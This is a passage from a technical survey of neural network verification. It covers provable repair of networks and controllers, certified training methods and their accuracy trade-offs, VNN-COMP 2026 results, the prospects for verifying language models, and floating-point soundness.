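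### Guaranteed repairs and their side effects

Correcting a network's output for one input can make its outputs for others worse. Multiplying the small network's output by 0.75 also lowers y from 1 to 0.75 at (0.5, 0), where y was already acceptable. Subtracting ReLU(y − 1.5) instead clips the output at 1.5 and leaves every acceptable output unchanged. Few repairs are this simple, because most networks have no single output that can be clipped without affecting the task.

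Sotoudeh and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, posed the problem of repairing a network so that it is guaranteed to meet its specification. Their method, PRDNN, and a later one, APRNN, change weights near the end of the network. Both keep the neurons' activation patterns fixed, so the output depends linearly on the weight changes and a linear program can find them. But for a box of inputs, APRNN has to consider every corner, and a box in 16 input dimensions has 65,536 corners. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, report that such a repair took more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory.

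Ma and colleagues' own tool, ProRepair, repeats the worst-input test from the start of this section. It uses linear bounds to estimate the worst input in each region, then runs the real network on that input. If the violation is real, ProRepair finds a small box of intermediate values from which the later layers provably give the right answer, and trains the early layers to send the counterexample into that box. It splits every region that it still cannot prove and repeats the process until linear bounds prove them all.

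ProRepair corrected all 36 violations of a safety property in a set of aircraft networks, while the best earlier method corrected eight. Ma and colleagues also tested repairs of image classifiers with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that cause wrong answers. Each tool had to correct the classifier's answers on 50 images containing the trigger. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images before and after repair, for two types of backdoor.

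| Images and backdoor | Before | ProRepair | PRDNN | APRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, Blend | 95.8% | 94.1% | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Traffic signs, Blend | 98.5% | 97.2% | 62.0% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 94.8% | 90.4% | 80.7% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-10, BNA2O | 93.6% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.9% |

All three tools corrected the 50 images in every row, but the two older ones sometimes made the classifier much less accurate, by about 40 percentage points on the traffic signs. In the last row, they reduced accuracy less than ProRepair did, so changing the early layers is not always better.

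A repair guaranteed on 50 images may also fail on other images with the same trigger. On the traffic signs, ProRepair corrected 90% of these other images, PRDNN 10% and APRNN 7%. A guarantee that covers a whole region avoids this problem for every input in that region. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses interval bounds to give such guarantees when correcting discrimination between similar individuals.

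Repairs without a guarantee can have milder side effects. *DeepProv* (2025) modified selected neurons in a digit classifier, which raised its accuracy under one strong attack from 3.5% to 73.8% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images only from 97.7% to 97.0%. But the repair was tested only against particular attacks, and a different one might still succeed.

### Repairing a controller

A controller's mistake may come long before the violation it causes. A car may hit an obstacle despite braking as hard as possible in the last second, because it was going too fast several seconds earlier. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces a failed proof back through time. Its method, ReachECO, computes the reachable states step by step until some of them may become unsafe. It then looks for a different action that keeps those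 states safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that leads to a safe continuation one step longer.

The method applies to controllers that divide the states into a finite grid of cells and choose one fixed action for each cell. A repair changes the action in certain cells and leaves the others unchanged. Because the cells and actions are finite in number, Kresse and colleagues can prove that the procedure ends, provided that its solver finds a consistent set of changes whenever one exists. Any controller it returns as repaired is proven safe for the time span checked.

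In tests on five cruise controllers that must not hit the car in front, ReachECO was given the states from which a collision is unavoidable. It repaired all five in about 2 seconds each and changed 8% of their behaviour. A version without this information, which considers only full braking as a correction, took 19 seconds and changed 13%. Retraining the controllers on counterexamples took 25 seconds and changed 97%. An existing patching method changed only 1.2% of a ReLU controller's behaviour, but the available verifier could not check the patched network.

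A repair can be useful even when nobody knows whether the violation was real. In one ReachECO example, a controller for a simulated car behaved safely in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three time steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The test runs had almost never visited several of the repaired regions, so the original failure may have been a rare but real danger or just a result of the approximation.

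## Training a network so that approximations stay accurate

Unlike repair, which changes a network after a proof has failed, certified training uses a verifier's bounds from the start. It adjusts the weights to improve both the bounds and the network's answers. A fast approximation is then often accurate enough to prove properties of the finished network, but the network usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs than one trained without the bounds.

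### Training on the worst case

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's answers are. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss. If d_i is the correct label's score minus the score of wrong label i, the loss is

L = log(1 + sum over wrong labels i of exp(−d_i)).

A robust network should keep this loss low at every input in the box around each training example. Finding the largest loss in a box is as hard as exact verification, so training methods estimate it. Adversarial training searches the box for a bad input and uses the loss there, which is a lower bound because other inputs may be worse. Certified training replaces every d_i with a lower bound on d_i over the whole box. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss:

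L_cert = log(1 + sum over wrong labels i of exp(−d_i,low)).

With interval propagation, d_i,low takes little computation, and backpropagation can compute its derivative with respect to every weight.

For the small network, we can treat 2.5 − y as the lead of the correct label over a single wrong one. The smallest true lead is 0.5, so the worst-case loss is 0.47. With intervals, we can prove only that y is at most 4, so the bound on the lead is −1.5 and the corresponding loss is 1.70. An attack that stops at (0.8, 0) finds a lead of 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.34.

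To see how training can lower the interval loss, give x2 an adjustable weight v:

y = ReLU(x1 + v·x2) + ReLU(x1 − v·x2).

The original network has v = 1. For every v from 0 to 1, the true maximum is 2, but the interval bound is 2 + 2v and the linear bound is 2 + v. Intervals prove that y stays below 2.5 when v is below 0.25, and linear bounds prove it when v is below 0.5. But the network returns v at (0, 1), so lowering v to 0.25 lowers that output from 1 to 0.25. If the task depends on x2, lowering v makes the network easier to verify but worse at the task.

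### Raising the perturbation gradually

Interval bounds on a network with random weights are so wide that training at the full perturbation tends to be unstable. Training therefore starts at ε = 0, where the box is a single point and L_cert equals the ordinary loss, and raises ε to its target. As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the original interval method also moved gradually from one loss to the other, minimising

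κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_cert

while κ fell from 1 to 0. It needed hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data, to raise ε. Later methods shortened this by choosing initial weights that keep the intervals at a steady width from layer to layer.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, uses a schedule that raises ε linearly from 0 to 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 epochs. An ε of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

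### The tightness paradox

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that tighter bounds made training worse, even though they overstate the worst-case loss less. They trained the same digit classifier with five kinds of bounds and certified it at ε = 0.3 with the bounds used in training. The tightness score summarises how much each method can certify on an ordinary network.

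| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN with interval ranges | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% |

HBox treats affine layers exactly and encloses unstable ReLUs in intervals, so it can prove everything that intervals can. If training always found the best weights, hBox could not score lower than intervals. Its lower score therefore suggests that gradient-based training is not finding the best weights.

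Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that can mislead this search. The first is discontinuity, where a small change in a weight makes the bound jump. For example, the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and one trainable weight w, has a true minimum of 1 for every w up to 1. When w is at or just below 0, CROWN uses 0 as the lower bound on the ReLU and gets a lower bound of 1 for the network. Just above 0, it switches to x + w, and the network's bound drops to w. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1, and following its gradient increases w, although lowering w to 0 would raise the bound to 1. The interval bound does not have this jump.

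The second property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound can be as a function of the first layer's weights. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in these weights. In CROWN and DeepZ, the slopes of the upper lines, u/(u − l), combine from layer to layer, so with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

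Jovanović and colleagues also modified the relaxations to remove these faults, but improving one property often worsened another, and no modified version did better than intervals. Their results fit the explanation well, though other causes may contribute.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are the problem, averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights should help. The average is continuous even where the loss jumps. In the example above, averaging around w = 0 replaces the jump with a slope that leads back towards the better bound.

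Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They certified every network with the same complete verifier, so the bounds used in training did not limit what could be proved. On a small digit classifier at ε = 0.1, standard training gave 91.2% certified accuracy with intervals and 90.0% with DeepPoly. Smoothing raised the DeepPoly result to 91.5% and lowered the interval result to 87.0%. It did not solve the problem for large perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best smoothed result was 22.2%, compared with 25.7% for standard interval training.

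That version tried 256 variations of the weights at a time. A faster one averages the derivatives at two variations, which only doubles the computation. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it reached 59.3% certified accuracy with DeepPoly, compared with 56.4% for a leading interval-based method. But DeepPoly was too slow to train the seven-layer network that most researchers use, and interval-based methods reach more than 64% on that network. Intervals remain more practical partly because they can be used to train larger networks.

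### What makes intervals tight

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures propagation tightness, the width of the exact output range divided by the width of the interval range. A value of 1 means that the intervals are exact. In the small network, the exact range has width 2 and the interval range has width 4, so the tightness is 0.5. With the adjustable weight, the tightness is 1/(1 + v), which rises to 1 as v falls to 0.

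For two linear layers, intervals are exact only if, for each input and output, all paths between them have the same sign. The small network does not meet this condition when both neurons are active, because x2 reaches y with weight +1 through one neuron and −1 through the other. In a linear network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the condition generally leaves only 199 of the 10,000 signs in the combined weights free to choose.

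With random initial weights, tightness falls roughly with the square root of a layer's width and exponentially with depth. For a layer of 500 neurons, tightness is about 0.056. Interval training can raise it to 0.98, while adversarial training hardly changes it. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, adversarial training gave a tightness of 0.001 and an ordinary accuracy of 81.2%, while interval training gave a tightness of 0.803 and an accuracy of 63.0%.

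Width and depth also have different effects after training. When Mao and colleagues varied the depth from 3 to 13 layers, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven. Widening the seven-layer network, up to 16 times the usual width, kept raising that accuracy, but by less each time. On test images, doubling the width raised certified accuracy for perturbations of up to 2/255 from 55.9% to only 56.2%.

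### Losses between the attack and the bound

An attack understates the worst-case loss and intervals overstate it, so several methods aim between the two. SABR first attacks the network, then propagates intervals through a small box around the input it found. The small box has radius λ·ε and stays inside the full one. MTL-IBP instead blends the two losses:

(1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_cert.

On the small network, suppose the attack again stops at (0.8, 0). With λ = 0.2, SABR's box runs from 0.6 to 1 in x1 and from −0.2 to 0.2 in x2. Interval arithmetic on this box bounds y by 2.4, which gives a loss of 0.64. MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.48, very close to the true 0.47. Neither number is a guaranteed upper bound, so a sound verifier still has to check the finished network even if its training loss is low.

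Both methods constrain the weights less than pure interval training does. On the four-layer network above, SABR reached a tightness of only 0.182, but its ordinary accuracy was 75.6% and its certified accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 51.3% for interval training. If training relies too heavily on the attack, the network eventually becomes impossible to certify in a reasonable time.

The newest methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose behaviour the new network learns to imitate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which trains the new network to match the values just before the teacher's last layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains it to match the teacher's output probabilities and uses interval bounds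 in a separate part of the loss.

### Current accuracies

Published comparisons used to mix different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared the main methods under equal conditions in *CTBENCH*. The table combines their results with those that Melis and colleagues report for CC-Dist and AD-CERT. TinyImageNet is a harder set of small photographs with 200 categories. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy.

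| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3%, uncertified | 91.3%, uncertified | 48.0%, uncertified |
| Adversarial | 88.7%, about 0% | 78.7%, about 0% | 46.8%, about 0% |
| Intervals | 67.5%, 56.0% | 48.5%, 35.3% | 26.8%, 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9%, 63.6% | 52.7%, 35.3% | 30.6%, 21.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8%, 64.4% | 54.3%, 35.4% | 36.0%, 27.7% |
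| CC-Dist | 81.6%, 64.6% | 55.1%, 35.5% | 43.8%, 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2%, 65.1% | 53.7%, 35.8% | 40.1%, 28.2% |

The 0% figures for adversarial training come from only ten images per network, none of which the verifier could resolve within 1,000 seconds. De Palma checked 500 images for each teacher network and certified 1.2%, 0% and 17.4% of them, so the TinyImageNet figure in particular is too low.

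At a perturbation radius of 8/255, years of work have raised certified accuracy by barely half a percentage point over well-tuned interval training, though ordinary accuracy has improved more. The newest methods also differ by so little that which one leads can depend on tuning. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically over many settings of each method and found combinations that beat the published results. In their comparison, SABR was generally the better choice for high ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy.

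### Lighter measures

A less drastic approach is to train against attacks and add a penalty for unstable neurons. IBP-R penalises the area of each ReLU's relaxation, which shrinks as the neuron's input range narrows and is zero when the ReLU is stable. In De Palma's runs on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255, IBP-R reached 79.6% ordinary accuracy and 60.8% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy was about three points lower than SABR's, and it falls further behind at larger perturbations.

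Certified training also stabilises neurons without such a penalty. In the *CTBENCH* experiments on digits at ε = 0.1, interval training left about a third as many unstable neurons as the stronger of two adversarial methods. This shortens branch-and-bound, but stability also has a drawback, because a network whose neurons are all stable on a region is linear there.

Pruning removes weights or neurons that contribute little. Each removed weight takes a term out of the interval calculation, and removing unstable neurons leaves fewer cases to search. In the small network, for example, setting v to 0 makes the interval bound exact. The proof applies to the pruned network, so that is the one to deploy. A milder version penalises the absolute size of the weights during training, which pushes many of them towards zero.

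Training can also limit amplification. Le and colleagues add a penalty to the loss on the product of all the layers' straight-line amplifications. The penalty cut this product from 215.6 to 25.5 for their largest radio decoder. The certified limit on the average pixel error, which had been above 1 and therefore useless for pixels between 0 and 1, fell to 0.08.

Some networks have low amplification by design. SortNet's layers, for example, never amplify differences. It certifies 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, more than any ReLU network in the table, and its ordinary accuracy is 54.8%. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), adding synthetic training images can raise the certified accuracy of low-amplification networks by up to eight points.

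### Accuracy lost and proof time saved

Training happens once, but a verifier must check each input separately, so certified training can save a lot of time when there are many inputs. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN took an average of about 120 seconds per image on one set of CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification. For the adversarially trained networks in *CTBENCH*, verification ran for 1,000 seconds per image without reaching an answer.

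Pure interval training produces the networks that are easiest to verify. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, only 0.1% of CIFAR-10 images were neither certified nor successfully attacked, compared with 3.3% for MTL-IBP. But MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 8.4 percentage points higher, so the easiest network to verify does not necessarily have the highest certified accuracy.

The main objection is that training a network to be provable may make it worse overall. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT misclassifies 46% of ordinary images, while an ordinary network misclassifies 9%. Suppose the ordinary network fails on every attacked image and AD-CERT succeeds only on the attacked images it can certify. AD-CERT then gives more correct answers overall only if attackers alter more than about half of all images. At 2/255, the threshold is about 16%.

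Adversarial training is a stronger alternative. The better of the two adversarial methods in *CTBENCH* kept 79% ordinary accuracy at 8/255 and withstood a strong attack on 42% of images. It beat AD-CERT on both measures, but it cannot guarantee that a different attack will fail. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that the best uncertified network, trained with 300 million generated images, reaches 74% accuracy under attack. Requiring provable robustness can also restrict the choice of architecture. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, notes that until recently certified training worked with few kinds of network.

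The objection is much weaker on easy tasks. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, AD-CERT reaches an ordinary accuracy of 99.3% and certifies 98.5%, while an ordinary network reaches 99.5% accuracy. Small controllers can benefit too. In the navigation benchmark, CORA verified the more robust controller much faster. For photographs, certified training makes sense mainly when a guarantee matters more than many additional correct answers.

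## How much a time budget can prove

Most of the timings so far come from the developers of each method, who chose their own networks, computers and time limits. The annual competition VNN-COMP allows a fairer comparison, because its organisers run every tool on the same tasks and on machines that cost the same to rent.

### The competition in 2025 and 2026

A benchmark in VNN-COMP is a set of related tasks. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and that alpha-beta-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The 2026 competition, held in Lisbon in July, was larger. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools took part, and that the 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks contained 3,618 tasks.

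Every task has its own time limit, and the limits within a benchmark usually add up to six hours or less. A benchmark can allow 20 minutes per task if it has 18 tasks, but only 20 seconds if it has 1,080. Teams choose among three rented machines, and 10 of the 13 tools used the one with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card. A correct answer earns 10 points no matter how long it takes.

The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A benchmark of 12 tasks therefore counts as much as one of 1,080, which favours tools that accept many kinds of network. For example, a tool called Bright solved more tasks than NNV (2,048 to 1,991) but finished seventh to NNV's fifth, because Bright took part in 11 benchmarks and NNV in 19.

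These are the results of selected tools on the 3,373 regular tasks:

| Tool | Score, out of 2,400 | Proved | Refuted | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| NNV | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 | 59% |
| CORA | 1,056 | 878 | 898 | 53% |
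| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |
| nnenum | 489 | 683 | 695 | 41% |

A small team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Surprisingly, Vibecheck finished within 3% of alpha-beta-CROWN, which builds on years of research.

The ranking has some bias. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, participants vote on which benchmarks belong in the regular track, and many teams adjust their settings to each benchmark. The shares are also weak evidence of performance on ordinary tasks. Several benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can prove robust, and almost a third of all tasks come from one set of small sentence classifiers. Without that set, alpha-beta-CROWN's share falls to 91% and SuperSimple's to 32%.

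### Parameter count is a poor guide

The next table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks, ordered roughly by number of inputs. Parameters are the weights and biases that a network learns.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattices | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
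| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| 3-SAT puzzles | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Camera movement | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
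| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft networks, which took Reluplex days in 2017, are now easy to check. Three tools settled all 186 tasks, and PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an aircraft network, but alpha-beta-CROWN still proved all 18 of its properties. These cover input changes ranging from a single pixel to every input value. Fifteen of the proofs took 9 to 26 seconds, and the other three took about 18 minutes each.

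The two vision transformers, one with two layers and the other with three, have roughly one two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16. The property to verify is that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel alters the label of a CIFAR-10 image. Alpha-beta-CROWN did not settle 77 of these 200 tasks, which make up more than a third of all the tasks it failed to settle in the regular track.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, at about a second each. No tool found a counterexample, so the organisers counted these answers as correct. But for dozens of the tasks, only ACT reported a proof, and the designers had already removed every image on which a strong attack succeeded, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose an unsound verifier. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Until someone confirms its proofs, alpha-beta-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure.

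### What makes a task hard

The number of inputs that can vary matters more than the number of parameters. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input region into small boxes. Five tools settled every task on these networks, the largest of which has 67 million parameters. Changing one pixel of an image for VGG-16 also varies very few inputs, regardless of how many the network has.

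A network with few inputs can still be hard to verify. The drone networks have only 275 parameters and six inputs, but only alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 true properties. A stability proof has to cover a large region of states, and the margin is probably small in parts of it, so a verifier has to split the region into a great many boxes.

Perturbation size affects a task's difficulty partly by changing how many neurons are unstable. In the camera benchmark, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. Perturbations this small should leave most neurons stable, which would explain why several tools settled 99 of the 100 tasks despite the thousands of inputs.

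Stable neurons can be made unstable without changing what a network computes, and a benchmark called ReluSplitter uses this to produce harder tasks. Take the small network with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25. Both neurons are stable, and the bound on y is exactly 2. The first neuron's input s = x1 + x2 lies between 0.25 and 1.25, so on this region its output can also be written as

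0.75 + ReLU(s − 0.75) − ReLU(0.75 − s).

This equals s everywhere, but both new neurons are unstable, and the best linear bound on y rises to 2.25. Proving that y stays below 2.1 would now require splitting, even though the function, the region and the margin have not changed.

The margin explains why difficulty does not simply grow with the perturbation. Let both inputs of the small network range from −r to r. The true maximum of y is then 2r, and the linear bound is 3r. For the property that y stays below 2.5, there are three ranges of r:

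- Below 0.83, the linear bound proves the property at once.
- From 0.83 to 1.25, the property is true, but the verifier has to refine the bound.
- From 1.25 upwards, the property is false. At r = 1.3, about 2% of the region violates it, and at r = 2, about 22% does.

The hardest tasks are those near the point where the property stops being true, because the margin is small just below that point and counterexamples are rare just above it.

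The traffic-sign results fit this pattern. Each image appears with five radii, from 1 to 15. The results come in groups of five, and the solving time falls steadily within each group, presumably as the radius grows. In one group, alpha-beta-CROWN did not solve the first task, then took 246, 3.4, 2.2 and 1.8 seconds to find counterexamples for the rest. Eight of the nine tasks it did not solve come first in their group. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. These networks use a sign function that jumps between −1 and 1, which may also make them hard to bound.

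How a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. For a benchmark of networks trained with MTL-IBP, the designer first ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of the images for a wide CIFAR-10 network trained for changes of up to 2/255, but on only 1.3% for a network of the same design trained and tested at 8/255. It could refute about twice as many images at the larger radius, and training for larger perturbations also tends to tighten the bounds. Across all six networks, the 2,994 images that timed out took almost 35 days of computing time.

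### Starting with the quickest methods

A verifier does not know in advance how hard a task is, so most tools start with quick methods and move on to slower ones only if those fail. NNV works in four stages:

1. It runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs and looks for a counterexample.
2. It computes a loose over-approximation with star sets.
3. If that fails, it computes a tighter one, using zonotopes to narrow the neurons' ranges first.
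4. If that fails too, it uses exact star sets where possible, until it has an answer or runs out of time.

On some benchmarks, NNV skips the early approximations and starts with a more precise one. nnenum also combines several levels of approximation, using zonotopes and bounds similar to DeepPoly's alongside star sets. It can fall back on exact analysis, so it is complete for ReLU networks. nnenum, which runs only on CPUs, settled every task on two benchmarks, including one on predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts, but none on CIFAR-100.

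SuperSimple, a baseline verifier, shows roughly how far the early stages get on their own. It only attacks the network, runs CROWN, and then tunes the slopes with alpha-CROWN. It found 85% as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. On a malware benchmark, it settled 149 of 150 tasks, so more elaborate methods could have settled at most one more.

The best kind of attack depends on the number of inputs. SuperSimple follows the network's derivatives towards a violation, while NNV relies on samples. On CIFAR-100, which has 3,072 inputs, SuperSimple found all 33 known counterexamples and NNV found 12. SobolBox combines spread-out samples with local optimisation. On the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, it found 42 of 47 counterexamples and SuperSimple found 38.

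### Spending a fixed budget

The competition fixes a limit for each task, so a tool cannot save time on easy tasks and spend it on hard ones. A user with many properties to check and one total budget can. The results suggest this order:

1. Attack every task for a few seconds, using derivatives for images and adding samples when there are few inputs.
2. Run CROWN on the tasks that survive, and tune the slopes briefly where the bound is too loose.
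3. Rank the remaining tasks by how far the bound is beyond the threshold. Tasks that miss by little are likely to need the fewest splits.
4. Run branch-and-bound in that order, splitting inputs when there are few of them and neurons otherwise.
5. Use what is left for cutting planes or an exact solver, on tasks with few unstable neurons.

Suppose a verifier has 20,000 seconds for 200 tasks, or 100 seconds per task. A first pass of 5 seconds per task takes 1,000 seconds. If it settles half the tasks, the other 100 can have 190 seconds each.

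Extra time may still help less than expected. On the first 100 transformer tasks, with a 100-second limit, most of alpha-beta-CROWN's proofs took less than 4 seconds, and most of the others took between 22 and 55 seconds. If a task has made no progress after several minutes, a tighter relaxation or a retrained network would probably help more than a longer run.

### What this means for large language models

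The transformer classifiers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. Transformers also appear in the image-generator benchmark, whose networks have up to 68 million parameters. Only five inputs vary in that benchmark, and the property to verify is that a generated picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, so size alone does not rule out verifying a language model. Other obstacles are more serious. If ten words in a prompt each have five possible replacements, there are about 60 million versions of the prompt, and a box around the word vectors also contains points that match no words. A language model also feeds each word it produces back into itself, so errors can build up as they do in a controller that acts at every time step. And for most prompts, nobody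 can write down the condition that a good answer has to satisfy.

The competition's sentence classifiers avoid these obstacles because verifiers check only a small part of the system. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the embedding, for example to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the designers generated reworded versions and computed the smallest box that contains their embeddings. Verifiers try to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

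This kind of proof covers the small network but not Sentence-BERT, and a new rewording could fall outside the box. The 662 refuted properties are also hard to interpret, because the violating point may not be the embedding of any real sentence. The designers suggest that such classifiers could filter inputs to larger systems.

People who expect verification to reach large models can point to its progress. Tasks that took days in 2017 now take seconds, and tools can verify some properties of VGG-16. NeuralSAT's developers have started work on ZonoGPT, a method for large GPT models. But this progress concerns narrow properties, mostly small changes to an input, and none of the competition's benchmarks checks the text that a language model writes.

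The alternative is to leave the language model unverified and check what it produces. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) tested this with 12,504 formal specifications, mathematical statements of what a program has to do. For each one, language models had to write a program and whatever a proof checker needed to confirm that the program met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier), 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean (a proof assistant). Those figures date from September 2025, and models have improved considerably since.

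The same approach works for controllers. One benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a system safe from every state that its safety certificate allows. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 12 tasks, proving the property in six and refuting it in six. An engineer could check a similar controller designed by an AI system in the same way.

Checking a program that an AI has written already gives usable guarantees, which nobody has yet obtained for the general behaviour of a large language model. But it helps only when someone can state precisely what the program should do. It gives no assurance about the advice a model gives in conversation, or about what an AI agent does while writing the program.

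A language model wrote most of Vibecheck's code, and no one has proved that code correct. The counterexamples Vibecheck finds are easy to check, but a bug in the code could make any of its 1,947 proofs wrong.

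## Checking the verifier's answer

Like Vibecheck, other verifiers could produce wrong proofs because of bugs, even when their methods are sound on paper. A sound method implemented without bugs can still produce a misleading proof, because most proofs describe a network that computes with real numbers, while the network in use rounds the result of almost every operation.

### How rounding changes the answer

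Computers usually run neural networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits. A 64-bit number keeps 53 of them, so just above 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) it can represent only every second whole number. The sum 2^53 + 1 falls halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it back to 2^53. Therefore

(2^53 + 1) + 1 gives 2^53, but

2^53 + (1 + 1) gives 2^53 + 2.

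Few networks contain numbers this large, but smaller differences of the same kind appear whenever a neuron adds hundreds of terms. Many networks also run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps only 24 binary digits.

The order of the additions often depends on the software and hardware. According to *TAO* (2025), results vary because programs add terms in different orders, merge several operations into one, or schedule the work differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that the verifiers it tested are not sound for networks as deployed.

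### Outward rounding

A verifier also has to round its bounds. When x1 lies between 0 and 1, the linear bound on the small network is 8/3. The nearest 64-bit number is slightly less than 8/3, so storing it understates the upper bound. The error is harmless here because the true maximum is 2, but it could produce a false proof if the bound equaled the true maximum and was almost equal to the threshold.

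Outward rounding prevents rounding errors from making the bounds invalid by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. This loosens the bounds slightly with each operation. It also requires different rounding rules for the two bounds, while the fastest matrix routines on graphics processors generally round only to the nearest representable number.

Outward rounding has to follow the order of operations in the deployed network. Suppose a verifier computes 2^53 + (1 + 1). Neither addition needs rounding, so its interval contains only 2^53 + 2. A deployed network that adds from left to right returns 2^53, which is outside that interval. If the verifier also adds from left to right, it gets the interval from 2^53 to 2^53 + 4, which contains both results.

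If the order is unknown or may change, the verifier can use an error limit that holds for every order. Barring overflow and underflow, the rounding error in a sum of n products is at most about

n·u·(the sum of the products' absolute values),

where u is 2^−24 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2^−53 in 64-bit arithmetic. For 1,000 products in 32-bit arithmetic, n·u is about 0.00006. Later layers can amplify this error like any other.

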